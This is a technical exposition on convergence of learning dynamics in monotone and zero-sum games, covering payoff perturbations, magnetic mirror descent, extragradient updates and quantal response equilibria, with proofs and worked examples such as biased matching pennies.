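Cai, Luo and colleagues found a way to get last-iterate guarantees from any rule whose average converges. Each player runs the rule privately to propose a strategy xᵗ in each round, but plays the average of all proposals so far. The rule needs the payoffs that xᵗ would have met if every player had played their own proposal, and players can reconstruct these if payoffs are linear in the opponents' joint strategy. In the first round the proposal and the average coincide, so the player sees the payoff vector u¹. In the second round everyone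 plays the average of two proposals, so the player sees (u¹ + u²)/2 and recovers u² by doubling this and subtracting u¹. In round t the player multiplies the observed vector by t and subtracts u¹, …, uᵗ⁻¹. The private rule therefore receives the same payoffs as in ordinary play, and the strategies actually played are the averages of its proposals.

Applying the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights gives the best worst-case rate so far for last iterates in zero-sum polymatrix games. With n players, dᵢ actions for player i, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a step size η of at most 1/(2(n − 1)), no player can gain more than Σᵢ ln dᵢ/(ηT) by deviating after T rounds. For two players with 1,000 actions each, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 0.028. Earlier methods with a 1/T rate had bounds that grew with a power of the number of actions instead of its logarithm. Without the reduction,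 the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to approach equilibrium.

The guarantee holds in every round, without fixing T in advance. A guarantee for one known final round is easy to obtain, because the players can cycle until round T − 1 and then play their average. The reduction requires payoffs that are linear in the player's own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy, which excludes general concave-convex games. All players must also use it, since the reconstruction fails if an opponent plays something other than a running average. Each player still has to compute an average, so the reduction doesn't help when strategies are stored in neural networks. The main practical advantage of extragradient, optimistic and anchored steps is still that they avoid the average.

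### Linear rates for particular games

At a linear rate, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as in the xy game. This is consistent with the 1/√T lower bound because the factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate for optimistic gradient steps in two-player zero-sum matrix games, but the number of steps before this rate improves on the 1/√T bound may be exponential in the size of the game. Three results from 2026 extend linear rates to other learning rules.

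Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) study follow-the-regularised-leader with either optimistic or extragradient steps in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. In a harmonic game, the suitably weighted gains and losses from all the players' possible deviations sum to zero at every combination of actions. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic, and so are some games that are not monotone. Under a regularity condition that always holds for polymatrix games, the divergence from an equilibrium falls in proportion to exp(−γη²t), where η is the step size and γ depends on the game. Similarly, in the xy game, an extragradient step of size h removes a fraction of about h² of the squared distance to equilibrium. The result does not require a unique equilibrium, and they identify which equilibrium the players reach from a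 given start. They also prove that under the plain rule, without optimism, play in polymatrix harmonic games moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, as it does in the xy game.

Other methods are available when the equilibrium is not interior. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study multiplicative weights with a very large trial step, close to a best response, followed by a small actual step. In any two-player zero-sum matrix game, play reaches an approximate equilibrium at a geometric rate, with an accuracy that depends on the small step size. Geometric convergence to the exact equilibrium requires that it be unique, and the constants depend on the game. In experiments the method matched and sometimes beat optimistic gradient steps, but they proved that it is not a no-regret rule.

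The strongest poker programs use regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, if positive. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by playing it. The last iterate of a variant, regret matching⁺, can fail to converge even in a game with three actions per player. A newer variant adds a trial step and rescales the vector of accumulated regrets by its length. It had converged linearly in experiments, but nobody had explained why. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, traced the linear convergence to the step size, which is the inverse of that length. The length grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles at a positive value.

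They proved that the last iterate of this variant converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even if the game has many equilibria. The linear rate holds only near a unique equilibrium, and only if the limiting step size is small relative to the payoffs among the actions in use. The limit could be computed accurately enough to check this condition in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met it. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. The theorem does not bound how long play takes to come near the equilibrium, and that phase would take up most of the steps in a large game.

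## Proofs that a fixed perturbation makes learning converge

With a payoff perturbation of fixed strength μ, simple learning rules converge to the perturbed equilibrium at a linear rate in every monotone game with a Lipschitz gradient map. Unlike the linear rates for unperturbed payoffs, this rate depends only on μ, the step size and the Lipschitz constant L, so the players can know it in advance.

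### How a penalty makes a game strongly monotone

Let each player i subtract μψᵢ(xᵢ) from the payoff, where ψᵢ is differentiable and strongly convex with constant 1:

ψᵢ(x) ≥ ψᵢ(y) + ⟨∇ψᵢ(y), x − y⟩ + ½‖x − y‖² for all strategies x and y.

Exchanging x and y gives a second inequality. Adding the two cancels the values of ψᵢ and leaves

⟨∇ψᵢ(x) − ∇ψᵢ(y), x − y⟩ ≥ ‖x − y‖².

The gradient map of the perturbed game is F̂(z) = F(z) + μ∇ψ(z), where ψ is the sum of the players' penalty functions. For any two profiles z and z′,

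⟨F̂(z) − F̂(z′), z − z′⟩ = ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ + μ⟨∇ψ(z) − ∇ψ(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²,

because the original game is monotone and the first term on the right is at least zero. The perturbed game is therefore strongly monotone with constant μ, and it has exactly one equilibrium, ẑ. This holds even if the original game has many. If every payoff is constant, for instance, the only equilibrium of the perturbed game is the anchor.

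Each penalty depends only on one player's own strategy, so it changes only that player's own block of the Jacobian. In the xy game, a quadratic penalty for each player changes the Jacobian's rows from (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to (μ, 1) and (−1, μ). The cross effects between players still cancel in the symmetric part, whose eigenvalues rise from 0 to μ.

Entropy penalties call for a version of this argument that uses divergences. Let D be the Bregman divergence of ψ. Its definition gives the identity

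⟨∇ψ(z) − ∇ψ(z′), z − z′⟩ = D(z, z′) + D(z′, z),

so the perturbed game satisfies the strong monotonicity inequality with μ[D(z, z′) + D(z′, z)] on the right. Gao and Pavel (2020), in *Continuous-Time Convergence Rates in Potential and Monotone Games*, use the name relative strong monotonicity for this property.

### Gradient steps with a quadratic penalty

Suppose that the penalty is (μ/2)‖xᵢ − rᵢ‖² for each player, where rᵢ is the anchor. A simultaneous gradient step of size h in the perturbed game takes z to

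z′ = Π(z − hF(z) − hμ(z − r)).

As in the unperturbed game, comparing this step with a step from the equilibrium gives a bound on the new distance. The anchor cancels in the comparison, so

‖z′ − ẑ‖² ≤ ‖(1 − hμ)(z − ẑ) − h(F(z) − F(ẑ))‖².

Expanding the right side gives three terms. The first is (1 − hμ)²‖z − ẑ‖². The cross term is −2h(1 − hμ)⟨F(z) − F(ẑ), z − ẑ⟩, which monotonicity keeps at or below zero as long as hμ ≤ 1. The last is h²‖F(z) − F(ẑ)‖², which is at most h²L²‖z − ẑ‖². Together they give

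‖z′ − ẑ‖² ≤ ((1 − hμ)² + h²L²)‖z − ẑ‖².

Without the perturbation the factor was 1 + h²L². The perturbation lowers it by about 2hμ, which exceeds the overshoot h²L² when h is small, so learning with small enough steps always converges. If μ is at most L, the factor is below 1 whenever h < 2μ/(μ² + L²). It is smallest at h = μ/(μ² + L²), where it equals 1/(1 + μ²/L²). For small μ this is about 1 − μ²/L², so the number of steps needed grows as (L/μ)², and halving μ roughly quadruples it.

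The xy game shows that the bound cannot be improved. Let both players use quadratic penalties anchored at 0, so that the first pays xy + μx²/2 and the second pays −xy + μy²/2. The anchor is already the equilibrium, so the penalties do not move it. In complex notation, a step away from the boundary multiplies z by 1 − hμ + ih, and the squared distance to the equilibrium by

(1 − hμ)² + h² = 1 − 2hμ + h²(1 + μ²).

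This is below 1 exactly when h < 2μ/(1 + μ²), the general condition with L = 1. For μ = 0.1 the limit is about 0.198. With h = 0.1 the distance shrinks tenfold in 463 steps, the same number of steps the unperturbed spiral takes to grow tenfold. If the players reduce μ to 0.01 and keep h = 0.1, they spiral outwards again, because h must now be below 0.02. Even at the best step size, shrinking the distance tenfold then takes about 46,000 steps.

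Strong monotonicity is sufficient for a linear rate but not necessary. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto et al., 2025) penalises only one player in a two-player zero-sum game. The perturbed game is monotone but not strongly monotone, because the symmetric part of its Jacobian is zero in the other player's directions. The paper proves that play still converges linearly if the players update alternately with step sizes of at most μ/(μ² + ‖A‖²), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. The rate contains a constant that depends on the game. In the continuous-time xy game, the players' distance from equilibrium decays roughly as exp(−μt/2) if only the first player has a penalty, and as exp(−μt) if both do. A penalty on one player also damps the other's motion because the two strategies are coupled.

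### Entropy and magnetic mirror descent

The quadratic argument does not apply directly to an entropy penalty. The gradient of the entropy grows without bound as a probability approaches zero, so F̂ is not Lipschitz, and an ordinary gradient step near the boundary can be arbitrarily long. Measuring distances with the same function that defines the penalty solves this problem.

Mirror descent generalises the projected gradient step. From profile z, the players move to the profile w that minimises h⟨F(z), w⟩ + D(w, z). If D is half the squared distance, this is the projected gradient step. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(h × payoff) and rescales the results to sum to one.

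Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, add the perturbation to this problem as a second divergence. In their method, magnetic mirror descent, the next profile z′ is the w that minimises

h⟨F(z), w⟩ + hμD(w, r) + D(w, z),

where the anchor r is what they name the magnet. For mixed strategies the solution has a closed form. Let p be a player's current strategy and q(a) the payoff that action a would earn against the opponents' current strategies. The new strategy p′ satisfies, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

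ln p′(a) = [ln p(a) + hμ(ln r(a) + q(a)/μ)] / (1 + hμ).

This is a weighted average of ln p(a) and ln r(a) + q(a)/μ. The second quantity is the logarithm of the logit response, which plays each action with probability proportional to r(a)exp(q(a)/μ) and is the best reply in the perturbed game. Each step moves the logarithm of the strategy a fraction hμ/(1 + hμ) of the way towards that of the best reply. The strategies stop changing only when each player's strategy is the logit response to the others' strategies. With a uniform anchor, this is a logit quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make errors.

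The convergence theorem covers any monotone F that is Lipschitz with constant L, in a norm for which ψ is strongly convex with constant 1. It also requires that ẑ lie where ψ is differentiable. Entropy penalties meet this condition automatically, since a logit response gives every action positive probability. If the step size is at most μ/L², then each step satisfies

D(ẑ, z′) ≤ D(ẑ, z)/(1 + hμ).

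The proof starts from the fact that z′ solves the minimisation problem. Writing g(w) = D(w, r) for the penalty, the first-order condition at z′ gives

D(ẑ, z′) ≤ D(ẑ, z) − D(z′, z) + h⟨F(z) + μ∇g(z′), ẑ − z′⟩.

The payoff gradient here comes from the old profile and the penalty gradient from the new one, because the update solves exactly for the penalty. If both came from z′, relative strong monotonicity and the variational inequality at ẑ would make the last term at most −hμ[D(ẑ, z′) + D(z′, ẑ)]. Using the old payoff gradient adds an error h⟨F(z) − F(z′), ẑ − z′⟩. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most

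hL‖z − z′‖‖z′ − ẑ‖ ≤ ½‖z − z′‖² + ½h²L²‖z′ − ẑ‖² ≤ D(z′, z) + h²L²D(z′, ẑ).

When these bounds are combined, D(z′, z) cancels and leaves

(1 + hμ)D(ẑ, z′) ≤ D(ẑ, z) + h(hL² − μ)D(z′, ẑ).

If h ≤ μ/L², the last term is not positive and the theorem follows. Of the two divergences the perturbation provides, D(z′, ẑ) offsets the error from the outdated gradient and D(ẑ, z′) gives the contraction.

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoff matrix A, L is the largest absolute payoff when the distance between a player's strategies is the sum of absolute differences in probability. Suppose the largest absolute payoff is 1, so that L = 1. At temperature μ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is 0.1, each step divides the divergence by 1.01, and the divergence halves in about 70 steps. At temperature 0.01, the largest permitted step is 0.01, each step divides the divergence by 1.0001, and halving takes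 about 6,900 steps. As with the quadratic penalty, a tenfold weaker perturbation makes learning a hundred times slower. The two factors are the same, since 1/(1 + hμ) at h = μ/L² equals 1/(1 + μ²/L²).

The number of actions has little effect on the bound. If both players start from the uniform strategy and have m and n actions, the initial divergence is at most ln m + ln n, which is about 9.2 with 100 actions each. By the bound, the divergence is then at most 0.001 after about 920 steps at temperature 0.1, or about 91,000 steps at temperature 0.01.

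Sokota and colleagues also apply the theorem to games with several moves and hidden information. They describe a strategy by its sequence form, which lists, for each action at each decision point, the probability that the player's own choices lead to that point and select that action. Expected payoffs are then linear in each player's strategy, as in a matrix game. The penalty is the sum of the negative entropies at all decision points, each weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead there. The resulting method was the first to use only gradients and converge at a linear rate to a quantal response equilibrium in such games. The penalty's strong convexity constant depends on the game, and the proof needs only that it is positive, so the permitted step size is less explicit than in a matrix game. Reinforcement learning programs usually apply the update separately at each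 decision point instead, which the theorem does not cover.

The anchor need not be uniform. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a game used to train language models on human preferences. Two policies each produce a response to a prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response, minus μ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is the anchor. Subtracting ½ from the preference probabilities leaves values of at most ½ in absolute value, so L = ½. The theorem then allows steps of up to 4μ when payoffs are exact.

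### Extragradient steps in the perturbed game

The limit h ≤ μ/L² arises only because the players use an outdated payoff gradient. If they could use the gradient at z′, the error term would vanish and the divergence would shrink by a factor of 1/(1 + hμ) for every h. That update is the perturbed counterpart of the proximal point method and is just as impractical.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, approximate this ideal rule in two-player zero-sum matrix games with an entropy penalty. Their predictive update first takes a trial step from the current strategy p,

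p̄(a) ∝ p(a)^(1 − hμ) × exp(h q(a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". It then takes the real step from the same p, using the payoffs q̄(a) that the actions would earn against the opponent's trial strategy:

p′(a) ∝ p(a)^(1 − hμ) × exp(h q̄(a)).

Both steps start from p and contain the same entropy term, so the look-ahead applies only to the payoffs of the original game. The standard extragradient method would also evaluate the entropy gradient at the trial point. Cen and colleagues attribute their simpler update and cleaner analysis to this difference.

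For any step size up to 1/(μ + 2L), the divergence from ẑ shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − hμ per step. The step size no longer has to shrink with the temperature, so the number of steps grows as L/μ instead of (L/μ)². The optimistic version, which uses one gradient per step, allows step sizes up to the smaller of 1/(2μ + 2L) and 1/(4L). The table compares the guarantees when the largest payoff is 1.

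| Method | Largest step size for small μ | Gradients per step | Steps to halve the divergence, μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and colleagues) | μ/L² | 1 | 70 | 6,900 |
| Predictive update (Cen and colleagues) | 1/(μ + 2L) | 2 | 14 | 139 |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights (Cen and colleagues) | 1/(4L) | 1 | 27 | 277 |

Counted in gradients, the last two methods are almost equal. At temperature 0.01 both are about 25 times cheaper than magnetic mirror descent.

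The same calculation can be done by hand in the xy game with quadratic penalties. The trial point is (1 − hμ + ih)z and the new point is (1 − hμ)z + ih(1 − hμ + ih)z, so each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − hμ)² − h² + h⁴(1 + μ²).

This is smaller than (1 − hμ)² whenever h is below 1/√(1 + μ²), which is close to 1 for small μ. The −h² improvement comes from the game and would nearly disappear if the players were weakly coupled. The factor (1 − hμ)² comes from the perturbation and remains however weak the coupling is, so the guarantee does not depend on any hidden property of the game.

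Cen and colleagues also prove that the logarithm of every action's probability converges at a linear rate. The relative error therefore shrinks even for rare actions, which a small overall divergence would not guarantee. The players may use different temperatures, in which case the larger one limits the step size and the smaller one sets the rate. They show that if the opponent plays a fixed strategy, the player converges to the logit response to it.

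The optimistic version also has a no-regret guarantee. With step sizes that decrease as 1/(μt), its regret in the perturbed game grows as ln T, whatever the opponent does. The extra penalty in each round is at most μ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so a temperature μ of order √(ln T/T) keeps regret in the original game at order √(T ln T).

### The continuous-time proof

In continuous time the players cannot overshoot, and the rate of convergence depends only on the perturbation. Perolat and colleagues prove this with the same quantity G used to show why learning cycles without a perturbation. Each player again uses follow-the-regularised-leader, but the payoffs now include the perturbation.

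Consider a two-player zero-sum game in which a player uses action a and the opponent uses action b. Let p and p₂ be their current strategies and r and r₂ their anchors. The player's payoff u(a, b) becomes

u(a, b) − μ ln(p(a)/r(a)) + μ ln(p₂(b)/r₂(b)).

The middle term, averaged over the player's own strategy, is −μKL(p, r), the usual perturbation. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum. It does not affect the player's choice because it depends only on what the opponent does.

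Let G be defined as before, with the perturbed equilibrium x̂ in place of x⋆. Its rate of change is the sum over players of what the current strategy earns minus what x̂ᵢ would earn against the current opponent. The scores, however, charge every action at the logarithm of its current probability, ln xᵢ(a). A player who really switched to x̂ᵢ would pay a charge based on ln x̂ᵢ(a) instead. Averaged over the actions in x̂ᵢ, the two charges differ by exactly μKL(x̂ᵢ, xᵢ). Writing ûᵢ for the perturbed payoffs,

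dG/dt = Σᵢ[ûᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) − ûᵢ(x̂)] − μΣᵢKL(x̂ᵢ, xᵢ).

The first sum cannot be positive, because no player gains by leaving the perturbed equilibrium. If μ = 0 and the equilibrium is interior, the first sum is zero, the second disappears, and G is constant, as in the recurrence proof. For any μ > 0, G falls at a rate of at least μ times the total divergence to x̂.

With negative entropies as regularisers, G is that total divergence up to a constant, so the divergence falls at least as fast as exp(−μt). With other regularisers, G still falls until play reaches x̂, but this argument does not give an exponential rate. The result also gives another proof that the perturbed equilibrium is unique, because the argument works with any equilibrium of the perturbed game as x̂, and one path of play cannot converge to two different points.

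Comparing continuous time with discrete steps explains the square of L/μ. At μ = 0.1, the continuous-time bound halves the divergence in ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 units of time. Magnetic mirror descent needs about 70 steps of size 0.1, or 7 units. At μ = 0.01, both take about 69 units, but the discrete steps are ten times smaller. One factor of 1/μ therefore comes from the time the perturbation needs to act, and the other from the small steps needed to control the overshoot. Gao and Pavel warn that a continuous-time rate need not hold in discrete time, because many discrete rules share the same continuous limit.

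For monotone games with several moves, Perolat and colleagues divide the penalty at each decision point by the probability that the other players' choices and chance lead there. The perturbed game then remains monotone, and the divergence, suitably weighted over decision points, falls as exp(−μt). This probability may be tiny, which makes the division awkward when a program estimates payoffs from sampled games. In two-player zero-sum games they can omit the division, but the rate becomes exp(−ζμt), where ζ is a lower bound, along the path of play, on the probability that the opponent and chance lead to any given decision point. In a long game ζ can be very small.

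### The penalty on movement and the penalty on payoffs

Magnetic mirror descent contains two penalties of the same form, and it is easy to take one for the other. A player with payoffs q chooses the next strategy w by maximising

⟨q, w⟩ − μKL(w, r) − (1/h)KL(w, p).

The last term penalises movement away from the current strategy p. Because p moves with the player, w equals p once play has stopped, and both the penalty and its gradient are zero. The term therefore affects the path the players take but not where they come to rest. The middle term penalises distance from a fixed anchor r. Its gradient is nonzero at rest unless the resting point is r, so it has to balance the payoff gradient. This changes the game and its equilibrium, which is why the formula for the logit response contains μ but not h.

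The method can fail in the xy game if either penalty is removed. With quadratic penalties anchored at 0, the update multiplies z by (1 + ih)/(1 + hμ). If μ = 0, the players take ordinary gradient steps and spiral outwards for every h. Without the penalty on movement, which corresponds to an infinite h, each player jumps to the best reply in the perturbed game. The distance to equilibrium is then multiplied by 1/μ in every round until a player reaches the boundary, so it grows if μ is below 1.

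In matching pennies, one learning step can change a player's strategy far less than a switch to the best reply would. Suppose both players show heads with probability 0.9. For the player who wins when the sides match, heads earns 0.8 and tails −0.8. With a uniform anchor, μ = 0.1 and h = 0.1, one step raises that player's probability of heads to 0.912, while the best reply in the perturbed game would be to show heads with odds of about nine million to one.

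Gao and Pavel give an example in which the same number can play either role. Their continuous-time mirror descent is follow-the-regularised-leader applied to payoff gradients, with each regulariser ψᵢ multiplied by ε. In this method, ε only sets how strongly the strategy reacts to the scores, and the resting points are the original equilibria. A larger ε slows learning in a strongly monotone game, and in matching pennies the players cycle for every ε.

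In the discounted version of the same rule, old scores decay over time. Because a player's score at an interior strategy equals ε∇ψᵢ(xᵢ) up to a constant, this decay has the same effect as subtracting the gradient of a penalty of strength ε. So ε is now the strength of both the regulariser and the perturbation, and play converges to the equilibrium of the payoffs uᵢ − εψᵢ. If scores decay at rate 1, the divergence in matching pennies falls as exp(−t) for every positive ε, because the rate is the ratio of the perturbation strength to the regulariser strength.

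The same pair of penalties occurs in training neural networks, where both are called regularisation. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, uses magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform anchor, so the perturbation is an entropy bonus. The penalty on movement is replaced by clipped updates in the style of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Reducing the clipping range tightens this limit but leaves the target unchanged, whereas reducing the entropy bonus moves the target.

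*NashDreamer* distinguishes this method from that of Perolat and colleagues, which changes the rewards instead of the update. The two methods are equivalent in games with one decision per player, where Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent with step size h is identical to ordinary mirror descent on the perturbed game with step size h/(1 + hμ). In games with several moves, they can lead to different perturbed equilibria. A penalty in the rewards also counts towards the value of earlier moves, so a player may steer towards positions where randomising later loses little payoff. If the update applies the penalty separately at each decision point, the values of earlier moves contain only the original payoffs.

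## Proofs about how far the perturbation moves the equilibrium

A learning rule that converges to the perturbed equilibrium x̂ leaves an error that further learning cannot remove. Its size depends on the game, the penalty and μ, but not on the learning rule. The amount players could still gain at x̂ by changing strategy is at most proportional to μ, with a constant that is easy to calculate in advance. No universal constant gives a similar bound on the distance from x̂ to an equilibrium.

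### A bound on what each player can gain

Player i's strategy x̂ᵢ maximises uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) − μψᵢ(xᵢ). Switching to another strategy y cannot raise this penalised payoff, and rearranging gives

uᵢ(y, x̂₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x̂) ≤ μ[ψᵢ(y) − ψᵢ(x̂ᵢ)].

The left side, the player's gain in the original game, is at most μ times the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. The argument does not use monotonicity, so the bound holds in every game. Monotonicity matters because it makes x̂ unique and ensures that the players can learn it.

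For an entropy penalty with a uniform anchor, ψᵢ is −H, which lies between −ln dᵢ and 0 for a player with dᵢ actions. Player i can therefore gain at most μ ln dᵢ by deviating from x̂, and the summed exploitability of x̂ is at most μ Σᵢ ln dᵢ. With a different anchor r, the penalty KL(y, r) can be as large as ln(1/r(a)), where a is the action with the lowest probability under r. If that probability is 0.001, the bound on the player's gain rises to about 6.9μ.

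A quadratic penalty (μ/2)‖xᵢ − rᵢ‖² gives a bound of the same order in μ. Two mixed strategies are at most √2 apart, so no player can gain more than μ by deviating from the perturbed equilibrium. With a uniform anchor the limit is μ(d − 1)/(2d), which is below μ/2 for any number of actions. Although this bound avoids the logarithm, quadratic penalties do not necessarily need fewer learning steps, because the number of steps depends on L/μ and L must be measured in the same norm as the penalty. If payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, L is at most 1 for an entropy penalty but can be as large as the number of actions for a quadratic one.

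The gap function satisfies the same bound. The variational inequality at x̂ gives ⟨F(x̂), x̂ − y⟩ ≤ μ⟨∇ψ(x̂), y − x̂⟩. Because ψ is convex, the right side is at most μ[ψ(y) − ψ(x̂)].

Stopping before the players reach x̂ adds a second source of error. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proves that a player can then gain by deviating at most μ ln d plus √2 times the length of their penalised payoff gradient, projected onto the directions that keep the probabilities summing to one.

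A lower μ makes x̂ less exploitable but slows learning. Suppose two players have 100 actions each, payoffs are at most 1, and the summed exploitability at x̂ must not exceed 0.01. The bound then requires μ to be about 0.0011. At that temperature, the predictive update of Cen and colleagues halves the divergence from x̂ in about 1,300 steps, while magnetic mirror descent needs about 590,000. Some learning rules may stop converging when μ is low. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) derives the same logarithmic bound for a variant of the replicator dynamics, but guarantees local stability only above a threshold temperature that depends on the game.

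### The logit quantal response equilibrium

With an entropy penalty and a uniform anchor, x̂ is the logit quantal response equilibrium. If qᵢ(a) is the payoff that action a earns against the other players' strategies at x̂, then

x̂ᵢ(a) = exp(qᵢ(a)/μ) / Σ_b exp(qᵢ(b)/μ).

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, started from statistical models of choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always, rather than from a penalty. Their equilibrium is a fixed point at which each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and expects the others to do the same, and they proved that it exists. Many authors write λ for 1/μ and call it the precision. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) interprets the penalty as the effort of processing information, so that a player randomises because working out the best action is laborious.

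The formula also gives the exact gain available to each player. Taking logarithms shows that q(a) equals μ ln x̂(a) plus a constant, so the action that the player uses most is also the best reply. Subtracting the player's average payoff from the payoff of this action leaves

gain = μ[ln max x̂(a) + H(x̂)].

This result is from *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte et al., 2024), which also calculates the largest possible gain. The worst case is a player whose best action beats all the others by the same margin. If the margin is small, a mistake loses little payoff, and if it is large, the player rarely makes one, so the gain is largest at a margin in between. The paper's formula simplifies to μw, where w solves w·e^(1+w) = d − 1.

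| Number of actions d | Simple bound, ln d | Largest possible gain divided by μ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.101 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 2.629 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 4.420 |

The simple bound is therefore about 2.5 times too large for two actions, and becomes relatively tighter as the number of actions grows.

### Biased matching pennies at several temperatures

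Perolat and colleagues illustrate the shift with a biased version of matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player chooses between two actions. The first player wins 1 if both choose the first action, wins 10 if both choose the second, and loses 1 if they choose differently.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose their first actions. The first player earns 13q − 11 more from their first action than from their second. For the second player, this difference is 11 − 13p. Both differences are zero at the Nash equilibrium, so p = q = 11/13, or about 0.846.

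With entropy penalties at temperature μ, the logarithm of each player's odds equals the payoff difference divided by μ:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (13q − 11)/μ and ln(q/(1 − q)) = (11 − 13p)/μ.

At μ = 1 the solution is p = 0.675 and q = 0.902. The first player plays the second action with probability 0.325 and would gain 0.731 by playing the first action instead, so its expected gain from deviating is 0.238. The same calculation gives 0.217 for the second player. The summed exploitability is 0.455, below both the simple bound of 2 ln 2 = 1.386 and the sharp bound of 0.557.

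| Temperature μ | p | q | Summed exploitability | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 | 13.86 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.455 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.0524 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.0052 | 0.0139 |

At low temperatures the exploitability is close to 0.52μ, so it falls in proportion to μ, as the bound does.

The anchor is the uniform strategy, but at μ = 1 only the first player moves towards it. The entropy penalty makes the first player choose the second action more often. This raises the second player's risk of losing 10, so its first action becomes more attractive, and this effect outweighs its own entropy penalty. At μ = 2.64 the two effects cancel, so the second player plays the Nash probability of 11/13, while the first player chooses both actions equally often. The first player's strategy differs from its Nash value at every positive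 temperature.

### How far the strategies themselves move

Exploitability measures payoffs, and a profile with low exploitability can still be far from every equilibrium. For the strategies, monotonicity provides a bound that does not contain μ at all. Let x⋆ be any equilibrium of the original game, let g(w) = D(w, r) be the penalty, and set x = x⋆ in the variational inequality of the perturbed game:

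⟨F(x̂) + μ∇g(x̂), x⋆ − x̂⟩ ≥ 0.

The Minty form of the original inequality gives ⟨F(x̂), x̂ − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0. Adding the two cancels F and leaves ⟨∇g(x̂), x⋆ − x̂⟩ ≥ 0, which by the definition of the Bregman divergence is the same as

D(x⋆, x̂) + D(x̂, r) ≤ D(x⋆, r).

So in terms of divergence, x̂ is at least as close to every equilibrium as the anchor is, for any μ. The inequality holds with equality in finite monotone games with an interior equilibrium, because both starting inequalities do. In the biased game at μ = 1, the two terms on the left are 0.092 and 0.436, and the right side is 0.528. The divergences are sums over both players, so one player alone can move away from the anchor.

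How fast x̂ approaches an equilibrium as μ falls depends on the game. In a game that is already strongly monotone with constant α, a quadratic penalty moves the equilibrium by at most μ/(α + μ) times the distance between x⋆ and the anchor. With a penalty anchored at zero output, each Cournot firm produces 9/(3 + μ) units instead of 3, or 2.90 at μ = 0.1. Each firm could then gain only about 0.02 by deviating, because its payoff is nearly flat around its best output, so the gain shrinks as μ².

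Monotone games can also have much larger shifts. One example is a single player with payoff −x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1 and a quadratic penalty anchored at 1. The perturbed optimum solves 4x³ = μ(1 − x), so it is close to the cube root of μ/4 when μ is small. At μ = 0.001 the optimum shifts by about 0.062, or 62 times μ, although the loss in payoff is only about 0.000015.

Finite two-player zero-sum games lie between these cases. Each has a constant α > 0 such that a strategy at distance δ from a player's set of equilibrium strategies earns at least αδ less than the value of the game against a best reply. Abe and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chen-Yu Wei and others for this fact. Together with the bound on exploitability, it implies that the distance from x̂ to the nearest equilibrium is at most proportional to μ/α. But α depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small.

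### When the anchor is nearly an equilibrium

If the anchor is itself an equilibrium, the divergence inequality gives D(x̂, r) = 0, so the perturbation does not move it. This is why a player can remove the shift by moving the anchor to x̂ and learning again. An anchor close to equilibrium should therefore cause only a small shift. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, turned this into a bound for two-player zero-sum games. They study programs that keep improving a trained strategy during play. They use that strategy as a fixed anchor and ask how much the extra computation could harm it.

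Let ε be the summed exploitability of the anchor. At x̂, neither player can gain in the perturbed game by switching to the anchor, where the penalty is zero. For the first player this means

u₁(r₁, x̂₂) ≤ u₁(x̂) − μD(x̂₁, r₁).

The second player has a matching inequality. Adding them cancels u₁(x̂), and the payoffs that remain differ by at most ε, so

D(x̂₁, r₁) + D(x̂₂, r₂) ≤ ε/μ.

For an entropy penalty, Pinsker's inequality converts these divergences into differences in probability. If M is the largest absolute payoff, the summed exploitability of x̂ is at most

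ε + M√(4ε/μ).

The proof in the paper bounds the divergences in both directions at once, which would allow a 2 in place of the 4.

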